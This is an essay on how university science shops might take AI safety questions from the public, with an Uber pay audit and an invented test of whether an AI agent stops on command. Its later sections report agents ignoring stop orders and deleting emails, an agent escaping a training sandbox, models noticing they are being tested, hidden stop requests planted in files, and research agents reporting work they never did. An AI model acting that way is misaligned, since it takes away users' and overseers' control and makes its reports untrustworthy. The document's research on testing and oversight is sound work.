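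## Who takes up the public's questions about AI

In 2023 the Dutch research agenda added AI to its route on big data. Waag Futurelab, a research organisation in Amsterdam, then set out to learn what the public wanted from AI research. According to van der Burg and van den Ende's *Een maatschappelijke onderzoeksagenda voor AI* (2024), 1,327 people in a representative Dutch sample each picked three themes from a list of twelve in March 2024. The most popular theme was fake news, fake photos and polarisation (58 per cent), followed by concentrations of power (37 per cent) and surveillance and freedom (33 per cent). Worries seem to have guided these choices more than hopes, since 81 per cent thought medical uses of AI important but only 26 per cent put health among their three themes.

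The list came from an earlier round of panels and questionnaires with 96 people, mostly from Waag's network. None of the twelve titles mentions an AI system that escapes its developers' control, so the survey can't show how many people would have chosen that subject. The survey also produced themes instead of questions. "Fake news", for example, could cover both a study of faked election videos and one of how well pensioners recognise a cloned voice.

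American pollsters have asked more directly about danger. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report a poll in which 64 per cent of adults agreed with the article's title, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, and 8 per cent thought development was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats considered the risks very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans.

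Public concern about AI has also grown. In polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, the share of people more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults and let them explain their answers. Among those who rated the risks of AI as high, 18 per cent were mainly worried about its effect on accurate information and 17 per cent doubted that people could control it.

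### Worries and questions

Many of these answers are opinions about what governments should do. Research can inform a judgement about whether AI is moving too fast, but it can't settle the question, because the answer also depends on how much risk people will accept. Other answers are predictions. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. No study can tell him whether he will still have a job in ten years. A researcher could find out how many driverless trucks use that road now and what the local haulage firms have ordered, but Theusch didn't ask that, and a pollster has no reason to help him turn his concern into a question research can answer. In a science shop, the mediator helps people do this at the intake meeting.

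Public deliberations give people more time to think, but they tend to end in recommendations. In November 2025, 40 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland met in a citizens' assembly, and the organisers also surveyed 734 people. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the resulting 20 proposals, which centre on privacy, transparency and human control. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado debated a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the law does not cover generative AI such as chatbots. In both cases, the organisers wanted to know what rules people would support.

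In an older exercise, described by Citizens Foundation (2023), 1,000 Americans compared pairs of statements about making AI safe for the public and could add their own. Participants wrote 44 of the 136 statements in the final pool, including all of the top five. This is a reason to be careful with fixed lists like Waag's, since the people who write them may leave out what matters most to everyone else. Here too, though, participants wrote what they wanted somebody to ensure, and nobody had to research anything for them afterwards.

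### Where a group can take a question

A group that does want something found out has several places to go. The table compares them.

| Route | Who chooses the question | Who usually pays | What the group gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science shop | The group, with a mediator | The university | A report, if a student takes the question |
| University technology clinic | The group, within the services on offer | The university or a donor | Advice about its own systems |
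| Audit with outside researchers | The group and the researchers | Universities, charities, the group itself | An answer, if they can get the data |
| Journalists' investigation | The newsroom | The newsroom | A published story, if the newsroom is interested |
| Incident database | Nobody; people report events | Charities or public bodies | A public record of the event |
| Complaint to a regulator | The group, within the regulator's legal powers | The state | At best, a decision on whether someone broke the law |
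| Grant from a government AI institute | The institute and the applicants | The state | Money for research, if it can compete for it |

Science shops have done little work on AI so far, at least at Groningen. Mulder mentions that students from its philosophy shop worked with a regional newspaper on concerns about letting an algorithm select the news. He gives the project only one sentence, so it is unclear whether the students examined the software or discussed what a good selection would look like. Judging by the titles in the University of Groningen's list of publications for 2025, only one student study dealt with language models, and none tested an AI system. That one study compared how people talked about chess computers in the 1990s with how they now talk about language models in the creative industries.

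The list does not show whether groups failed to ask or the shops failed to find anyone to answer. However, Vincent Hazelhoff, who works for the arts faculty's shop, used a column in the annual report to ask what a planned "AI factory" with a supercomputer would do for the province. Up to 60 million euros for it is to come from funds meant to compensate Groningen for earthquake damage. Hazelhoff wondered how farmers in Borgercompagnie or elderly Turkish residents of Veendam would benefit. A village association could bring a similar question to the shop.

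The shops also work with the IT Law Service Centre, where law students give free advice on privacy, copyright and similar matters. The students promise an answer by email within two weeks, far sooner than a thesis project could provide one. A sports club can ask them, for example, whether it may publish a volunteer's photographs. They can explain what the law requires of a company that uses an AI tool, but investigating what the tool does is outside their role.

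Cybersecurity clinics, mostly at American universities, resemble the science shops more closely. Supervised students help charities, schools and small local governments protect their computers, usually for free. The client describes its situation and the clinic offers a fairly standard service, such as an assessment of weak points. A food bank that wants to use a chatbot could probably learn from a clinic which data to keep out of it. It would be less likely to learn whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in distress, because finding that out requires an experiment rather than a check of the food bank's own systems.

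Incident databases are useful at an earlier stage, when a group wants to know whether something has happened before. Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, which has been collecting cases since 2020, and editors decide whether to include it. The editors rely heavily on news stories, so a rise in recorded incidents may partly reflect more press coverage. They also do not investigate, so parents who report that a chatbot encouraged their child to self-harm add to the evidence for later researchers but will not learn from the database why it happened.

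Regulators can investigate, and they have legal powers that students lack. Under European data protection law, an authority that receives a complaint must tell the person within three months about its progress or outcome. The US Federal Trade Commission collects reports from consumers to detect patterns and does not resolve individual cases. In both places, a complaint has to allege that somebody broke a law, even though an AI system can be unsafe and still legal.

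Government AI institutes work most directly on the subject, and Britain's AI Security Institute has paid outside researchers to study the risks of AI. But the institute writes the call for proposals, and applicants need the skills and staff to compete. The small environmental groups that van de Klippe interviewed faced a similar problem. A residents' association could take part only by finding a university partner willing to put its question in the proposal.

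Journalists sometimes do the most thorough work. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, used public records to check a commercial program meant to predict who would commit another crime. They examined the scores it had given more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. Those people benefited from the scrutiny, but they could not have commissioned it, and a newsroom receives many more tips than it can follow up.

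### How much Uber takes from a fare

The audit that most resembles a science shop project began with a question from drivers. Uber used to keep a fixed share of every fare in Britain, first 20 per cent and later 25. In February 2023 it began to introduce "dynamic pricing", under which an algorithm sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see the fare in their weekly reports, and Uber barred them from asking passengers about it. One driver, who was paid £32 for a trip, had asked his passenger and learned that the fare was £64. He and his colleagues wanted to know how often this happened.

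*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes how five Oxford researchers worked on the problem for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. In Britain and the EU, people have a legal right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange to request theirs, and 258 drivers contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

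Each reply from Uber contained 40 to 45 files that were hard to interpret. The researchers wrote software to clean and combine them, and removed names and other identifying details before analysing the data. They also held a workshop where 15 drivers looked at early graphs and helped decide what to measure. The drivers wanted to know about pay, Uber's share, and the hours they spent waiting for a job. Some suspected that the algorithm offered them less work after they turned down a job.

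Uber's files had no trip number linking each fare to its payment, so the researchers matched the two by time. They could not calculate Uber's share for a year before dynamic pricing, because the files had stopped showing what the passenger paid. In the remaining data, they found that Uber still kept 25 per cent on average, as the company maintained, but its share for the median driver had risen from 25 to 29 per cent. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share was highest on expensive trips, on which drivers earned less per minute.

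Drivers' average hourly pay also fell, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation. This figure is based on all the time a driver was logged in and available, which is how an employment tribunal had counted it. Uber counts only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger, and by that measure pay fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Neither measure deducts drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour in the second year and 21 earned more.

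The first measure fell by 14 per cent and the second by only 3, so most of the loss came from longer waits between jobs. The drivers thought the waits were longer because Uber had recruited too many new drivers. If they were right, changing the pricing algorithm would not bring most of the money back. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers.

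They also calculated that what Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, had risen by 38 per cent, from £8.47 to £11.70. They do not mention adjusting for inflation, which was high in Britain between the two periods, so the real increase was probably smaller.

The evidence that Uber drivers' pay became less predictable is also doubtful, but for a different reason. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and falls below 0 when a model does worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. They concluded that what drivers had learned over the years might no longer help them. Yet a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 for 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 for 2024. It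 is hard to see why older trips should predict pay better than recent ones, so part of the drop may come from changes in Uber's files rather than its prices.

The drivers who took part had all signed up with an organisation that campaigns for them, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers. They were also a small fraction of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain. The researchers wanted their work to serve existing campaigns for workers, and they spent days in Worker Info Exchange's office and went to union meetings and protests. They could therefore be accused of bias, as could the decentralised Dutch shops of the 1970s.

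The Oxford team can defend its findings better than Koolman could in Limburg after he threw away his notes. It published its code and data, and it reported that Uber's average share was what the company had said. Drivers now have a reasonably good answer about how Uber splits fares, but the study did not resolve the suspicion about refused jobs. Drivers whose pay held up had accepted a slightly larger share of the jobs offered to them, but that does not show how the algorithm treats drivers who refuse jobs.

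### What outsiders are allowed to see

The same method could work for other systems that hold a file on each person. Binns and colleagues mention OpenSCHUFA, an earlier campaign in Germany that used access requests to study a common credit score. The method would help much less with a chatbot. Users can obtain a record of their own conversations, but it won't show how the chatbot answers other people or what it would do with access to somebody's email. To find that out, a researcher has to test the system or see the company's internal data.

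The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to internal data. Article 40 lets them request it from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study risks to society such as threats to elections or children's wellbeing. A national regulator must first approve the researchers, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. The detailed procedure has applied since October 2025.

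A parents' group could not make such a request, but an approved researcher could make one to answer the group's question. The researcher would need time to prepare the application and keep the data secure, so this route is a poor fit for a student with one semester. The right applies to large platforms and search engines, so it covers an AI model only if the model is part of one.

Testing a chatbot from the outside needs no approval, but it can break the company's terms of use, which commonly forbid attempts to get around a system's safeguards. Testers have to make such attempts to learn whether the safeguards work. A company can close a tester's account and might sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which AI companies would promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts, provided the researchers followed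 rules for disclosing what they found. Some companies offer access programmes, but then the company decides who may test its product. Researchers who test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, don't risk losing an account.

### Audits required by governments

Outside audits of AI companies are about to become more common in the United States. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, under a voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline. An Illinois law, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, requires large developers of the most advanced models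 to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028.

These audits may satisfy some of the people who told pollsters they wanted independent standards, but they don't give the public a way to ask questions. An auditor checks whether a developer meets a set standard, and a patients' association can't ask the auditor to find out how a chatbot handles questions about insulin. If the standard doesn't cover insulin, a developer could pass the audit without the association learning the answer.

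### A permanent place to ask

None of these routes is a standing service that takes AI safety questions from the public and finds someone to research them. Groningen's science shops come close, since they take questions on almost any subject, but they do not specialise in AI. A more specialised service may well exist, and a small university office for AI questions would be easy to overlook.

Connected by Data's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes giving communities around the world a voice in international decisions about AI, although it deals with governance more than research requests. After the Dutch survey, van der Burg and van den Ende recommended an organisation that would check AI systems, provide information and take reports of problems from the public. They also wanted research projects in which society is the client, so that companies, scientists and the government are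 not the only ones deciding which AI gets developed.

The second recommendation sounds much like a science shop, but "society" is a difficult client because nobody can attend an intake meeting on its behalf, explain how the answer would be used, or complain when a student has misunderstood the question. Worker Info Exchange could do all of this for the Uber drivers, and it already had their permission to ask for the data.

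## What a science shop for AI safety could and could not answer

The Uber drivers got an answer because the law entitled them to copies of their own records. A science shop for AI safety would often have no such right. Its clients would ask whether an AI system may cause serious harm, escape its users' or developers' control, or fail to behave as claimed. Companies hold much of the evidence needed to answer these questions. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that the kind of AI investigation possible depends first on what the investigator can access. A mediator could therefore begin by working out whether the answer can be found in public documents, in a product anyone can use, in an open-weight model or only inside a company.

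### What a student can reach

Public documents are the easiest source to work with. A disability organisation might want to know which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking and buying with little supervision, have a documented way to stop them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 agents and found a stop or pause function for 20. Four agents that work on their own had no documented stop function. Of 240 entries on safety, 135 were empty because the researchers found no public information. A supervised student could do the same search for the ten products that the organisation's members use most. Like the index, the search would cover only what companies have documented and would not test whether the stop functions work.

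Other questions about documents need more judgement. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks, which describe how a developer will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Companies had published some explanation for eight revisions, but these explanations omitted 64 per cent of the 392 material changes or mentioned them only in general terms. A master's student could follow one company's framework in this way, with a supervisor to check what counts as a material change.

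A student can test the behaviour of a publicly available product instead of reading promises about it. The student can show that a failure happens and estimate how often it happens in certain situations, but cannot show that it never happens. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that testers who see only a system's outputs cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs.

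An open-weight model also lets a student study its internal activity. Suppose a school wants to run such a model on its own server, and the parents' council asks whether the model's good behaviour in safety tests predicts how it will behave with pupils. The answer depends partly on whether the model can tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifiers would tell them apart more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models in eight experiments. A student who can program could repeat one of these experiments on the school's model, if the supervisor knows the methods. The result might not apply to the closed products that pupils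 use at home.

A science shop could not answer most questions about a company's internal models and records. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox, an environment meant to keep it enclosed. A digital rights group could reasonably ask why stopping it took so long and whether it would take as long again. A student could compare the published accounts, but only the company's logs would show who noticed what and when. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide how much access outsiders get, and they often allow only queries to the finished system. A mediator should explain this limit to the group at the intake meeting and suggest a regulator or a journalist instead.

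### An invented case: does the agent stop?

Suppose a consumer association has received letters from members who use a personal AI agent to sort their email and do their shopping. Some say the agent carried on after they told it to stop. The association asks a science shop, "Does it stop when you tell it to?"

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post, describes how Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, asked an agent in February 2026 to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until told. The agent started deleting emails and continued after Yue ordered it to stop from a phone, so Yue had to run to the computer. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 498 reports from users whose agents went beyond the task, and 276 about agents that took consequential steps without asking. Such reports show that the problem exists but not how common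 it is, because few people report an agent that stayed within its task.

The mediator first asks what the association would do with an answer. The association wants to advise its members, and to press the manufacturer for a change if the agent ignores members more than one time in a hundred. The mediator and the association then have to agree on what "stop" means. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an interruptible agent as one that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse at any point. Testing all of these is too much for one thesis, so the association chooses stopping. The mediator also asks how members try to stop the agent, because a button can cut off the program whatever the model is doing, whereas a typed message works only if the model responds to it. The members mostly type, so the student will test typed messages.

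The association, the student and the supervisor write down the rules before the first run. A run fails if the agent sends, deletes, buys or changes anything more than ten seconds after the message. The student can borrow realistic tasks from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, including inbox work, a trip to the airport and a few steps nobody had asked for. Some of the test mailboxes should be very large, because Yue's agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox and the trouble started with the much bigger real one.

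The student then prepares 300 different situations and runs each once. If the agent fails in a proportion p of all such situations, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is:

(1 − p)^n

With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, this comes to 4.9 per cent. So if all 300 runs are clean, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. When no run fails, dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same bound. The association could then tell its members that the agent probably fails less than one time in a hundred in situations like these.

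Six failures would give an estimate of 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. The association would know that the fault is real, but could not be certain that its rate exceeds the limit of 1 per cent. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the student would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 runs with one failure.

All these figures assume that the runs are independent. If the student used only 30 situations and ran each ten times, the ten results for each situation might always agree. The association would then learn no more from 300 runs than from 30, and the upper bound after a clean result would be nearly 10 per cent instead of 1. This mistake is easy to make because repeating a task is much less work than inventing a new one.

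### A real test of the same kind

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on seven models. They inserted a request to stop into records of half-finished programming work and noted how the model responded. In the main experiment of 63,000 trials, the models could check whether the request came from an authorised person. The highest failure rate was 11.7 per cent, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on tasks in a command-line terminal.

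A smaller experiment comes closer to the consumer association's question, because the models received a plain message they could not verify. Each model gave 300 responses on each of two sets of tasks. On the terminal tasks, the failure rate ranged from 3.7 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol to 47.5 per cent for Qwen. With differences this large, 300 responses are plenty to tell a good agent from a bad one.

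Biyani and colleagues allowed for related runs by resampling whole tasks when they calculated their intervals. This method does not capture the uncertainty when no run fails. Grok 4.6 stopped every time on one set of tasks, so its interval runs from 0 to 0 per cent. By the shortcut above, 300 responses without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 per cent, or higher if responses to the same task tend to agree.

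Two of their other findings would change the student's plan. In 77 per cent of the failures, the model carried on with the task without refusing, so the student has to check what happened in the mailbox as well as what the agent wrote. They also hid stop requests in files that the models read while working. The models should not stop for these requests, because they do not come from the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, and Qwen in none. A stranger's email could halt an agent that obeys every request to stop, so the student should add some runs with a false stop request.

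The student's work would still add something, because Biyani and colleagues tested programming tasks, blocked the commands the models issued, and did not check whether an agent that agreed to stop would later start again. The consumer association wants to know about a finished product with access to a real mailbox.

### What 300 runs leave open

Rare failures matter when a product has many users. If people gave an agent a million orders to stop in a day, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean a thousand ignored orders, yet the student would probably have seen no failures in 300 runs. The test also does not cover models that the company uses internally or has not yet released.

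A harder problem is that the agent may behave differently when it detects a test. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it can tell that a simulation has no real consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. It also cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as before, so detection may not always spoil a result.

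Realistic material reduces the risk that the agent recognizes the test. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate how likely each conversation was to be a test. Standard programming tasks scored about 0.95 or more out of 1. Recorded sessions with real developers scored 0.79 even with the stop request included, about the same as conversations from actual use. Members of a consumer association could provide realistic material by donating old mailboxes, with other people's names and addresses removed. The student still could not rule out that the agent noticed something odd about an account whose owner keeps telling it to stop.

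### Objections

Theses are slow, and even professional researchers struggle to keep up with new models. When Biyani and colleagues published results for GPT-5.6-Sol in October 2026, other researchers were already publishing results for GPT-6 Astra. A finding about one version may be out of date before the student graduates. The best remedy is to treat the test as the main product. If the student publishes the situations, scoring rules and software, others can repeat the test on the next version in a few days. The shop could also publish results before the thesis is finished, but neither step would help a group that needs an answer within a month.

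There may also be too few supervisors. A department with one specialist in AI safety can't ask that person to supervise twenty theses, and many universities probably have no such specialist. But the consumer association's project mostly needs someone who understands experiments and statistics, plus a few hours from someone who knows how agents work. A lawyer could supervise a comparison of safety frameworks. Only questions about how a model works internally need a specialist throughout, and a shop could share one with other universities.

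An AI company may fund a department's research, give it computing time or hire its graduates, and a supervisor who hopes for early access to the company's next model has a reason to avoid annoying it. A shop could require supervisors to declare such ties and find another supervisor when the ties are to the company under test. It could also buy ordinary subscriptions to the company's models, so that the project does not depend on access granted as a favour. These rules would protect a single project, but they would not stop a university board from worrying about a large donor. The provincial governor's letter about the Maastricht airport reports shows how such pressure can reach a university.

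Clients may want a particular answer. The consumer association has angry members and perhaps a magazine to sell, so before the first run it has to name the limit of one in a hundred and agree that the shop will publish the result even if the agent stays within that limit. The student should also test one or two competing agents, because a study of a single product can make an ordinary fault look exceptional. A group that refuses these conditions probably wants a campaign document and does not need a university to write it.

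Some results could help people do harm. A list of hidden messages that reliably halt an agent would be useful to its manufacturer and to a thief who wants to switch off someone's fraud alerts. In such a case, the shop could tell the manufacturer first, give it perhaps 90 days to fix the fault, and then publish the failure rate without the exact wording. It should turn down a question whose answer is itself a dangerous recipe, such as whether a chatbot can help somebody make a particular poison. Qualified laboratories can study such questions under conditions that a student project can't provide.

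The remaining objection is that the biggest questions are far beyond a student. One is whether people can keep control of systems much more capable than today's, and no number of test runs on a shopping agent will settle it. A mediator can sometimes find a smaller question inside a large one, such as whether a company has quietly dropped a promise to test for loss of control. But people may mistake the answer for an answer to the larger question, especially if they read it in a press release. An honest shop would have to tell many people who worry about AI that it can't help with what worries them most.

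### When AI agents do the analysis

AI agents can now write the software for the consumer association's test, prepare the 300 situations, run them and draft the report. If a person needs ten minutes to read the record of each run, 300 records take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500 hours. A student could manage the larger test by having an agent sort the records, then reading every record it flags and a random sample of the rest.

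The evidence on whether such work is reliable is mixed. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 open research problems each, mostly from scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers they produced met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the papers described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with 6 for the older GPT-5.6-Sol.

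GPT-6 Astra also served as the judge, which is a reason for caution. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had another model regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed twice as many. The problems, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, were also much harder than counting how often an agent ignores an order.

The kind of error that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found could easily occur in simple work too. They checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. In the consumer association's report, one agent's failure rate might appear under its competitor's name. Searching the files for the number would not reveal the mistake, because the number is there. A supervisor has to check which runs produced it.

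Human decisions at the right points seem to help a lot. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of producing social science with the same AI model. When AI handled every stage, 72 per cent of 100 runs had a critical failure. The share fell to 16 per cent when fixed code did the data work and statistics, and people approved the research question, the method and the decision to publish. The 16 per cent probably understates the problems with the second arrangement, since by a separate measure 35 per cent of its runs still lacked a credible argument about cause and effect. These three human decisions are much the same as those that a mediator, a supervisor and a steering committee already make.

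AI is more reliable when it has an existing result to check. The agent in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 77.4 per cent of 2,190 claims from 20 papers based on an American cancer registry. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) attributes most of its agents' recurring errors to gaps in the original studies' documentation. An older experiment, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), divided 288 researchers into 103 teams to check published studies. Teams without AI found more major errors than teams that used it, but the tools were much weaker than today's, so the result might be different now.

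Using AI for analysis would therefore mostly shift the work to checking rather than remove it. In Zhu's study of safety frameworks, for example, an AI system did the first coding of 710 commitments, but Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually, later re-examined 249 on which the AI coders disagreed with the existing codes, and then settled another 92 disagreements. No other person independently checked the coding, which Zhu calls the study's most serious limitation.

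Supervision would probably become the scarcest resource. Weak student reports are harder to spot now that an agent can turn a wrong number into a polished paragraph. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents may produce plausible analyses faster than anyone can verify them. Mediators, who are already short of time at Groningen, would also come under pressure. AI could help a client draft a question, but someone would still have to notice that the members type "stop" and never use the button.

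Someone must still take responsibility for the results, even when the analysis takes less work. The consumer association could use one company's AI agent to test a rival company's product without involving a university. If the manufacturer then disputed the result, the association would have no independent person to defend it. A university can provide that defence only if a member of staff has checked the work and will answer for it. The shop should also avoid using a company's own model to grade that company's product, or at least have a person regrade a sample.

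Science shops rely on students who do the research for academic credit, and AI may also disrupt this arrangement. If an AI agent does most of the work, examiners will want to know what the student did. The student could earn the credit by designing the test, finding errors in the agent's analysis and explaining the result to the client, which may be better training than reading 300 records.

### Paying professional researchers instead

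A donor who cares about AI safety might do better to fund a nonprofit research group or a government institute than a science shop. Their staff work full time, learn from one project to the next and can finish a test before the product changes. They can handle dangerous material and may persuade a company to give them access to an unreleased model. They are clearly the better choice for studying rare failures, internal records and the largest questions about control.

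Consumer organisations could also do some of the work, and those with their own laboratories would have little need of a student's help. The American organisation Consumer Reports plans to test benchmarks for whether AI systems are loyal to the people they act for.

A science shop's advantage is that the client chooses the question. Research groups and institutes choose their own, usually for good reasons, and may never study the AI agent that a tenants' association uses to report repairs. The shop also trains students who may later work in the field. It probably costs less per question, though the saving is worth little if the answer arrives too late, and there seem to be no figures for a fair comparison.

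A middle option is for an institute to pay for a mediator at a university, take on the questions that are too hard for students, and hear early about problems the public has run into. This would cost the institute little, but the shop would then depend on a funder with its own interests. If a donor has little money and no groups are waiting with questions, I would not expect a new shop to be the best use of that money, so the donor should look for clients first.

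### A minimum design

The cheapest host would be an existing science shop, which already has clients, a procedure and staff who know whom to call. It would need named professors in computer science, law and psychology who are willing to defend it, since many of the shops that closed had too few allies inside the university. Where there is no science shop, a law or cybersecurity clinic could host the work. One mediator should handle all the questions, as in a centralised shop.

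At a rough estimate, the shop would need one full-time mediator and a half-time employee who can test AI systems. At 100,000 euros for a full-time post, the salaries would cost 150,000 euros a year. Another 20,000 could pay for subscriptions, computing and occasional legal advice. The total is less than half what Wageningen's shop spent in 2022. AI developers should not help fund the shop. A foundation could pay for the first five years, but the university should agree in writing to take over the mediator's salary afterwards.

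The three usual criteria for clients would still work. The shop would add three more: it must be able to get the necessary access, the answer must not amount to instructions for causing harm, and the client must agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. The shop should publish a list of the questions it turns down, with the reasons, so that institutes and journalists can see what people wanted to know.

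The shop should rely on public documents, ordinary accounts and open-weight models, and accept a company's help only if the company gets no say over the result. Before a student tests a closed product, the university's lawyers should read its terms of use and decide whether the university will support the student if the company objects, so that the student never has to judge the risk alone.

The shop should have the final right to publish, rather than the client or the company. The client could have a few weeks to prepare a response, and the company could have the same time to point out factual errors. The public version should leave out only details that would help somebody cause harm. Each report should name the client, the product version and the dates of the test, and include whatever another student needs to repeat the test. To avoid leaving any student as exposed as Koolman was in Limburg,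 the shop should keep all the records, and a member of staff should speak to the press unless the student wants to.
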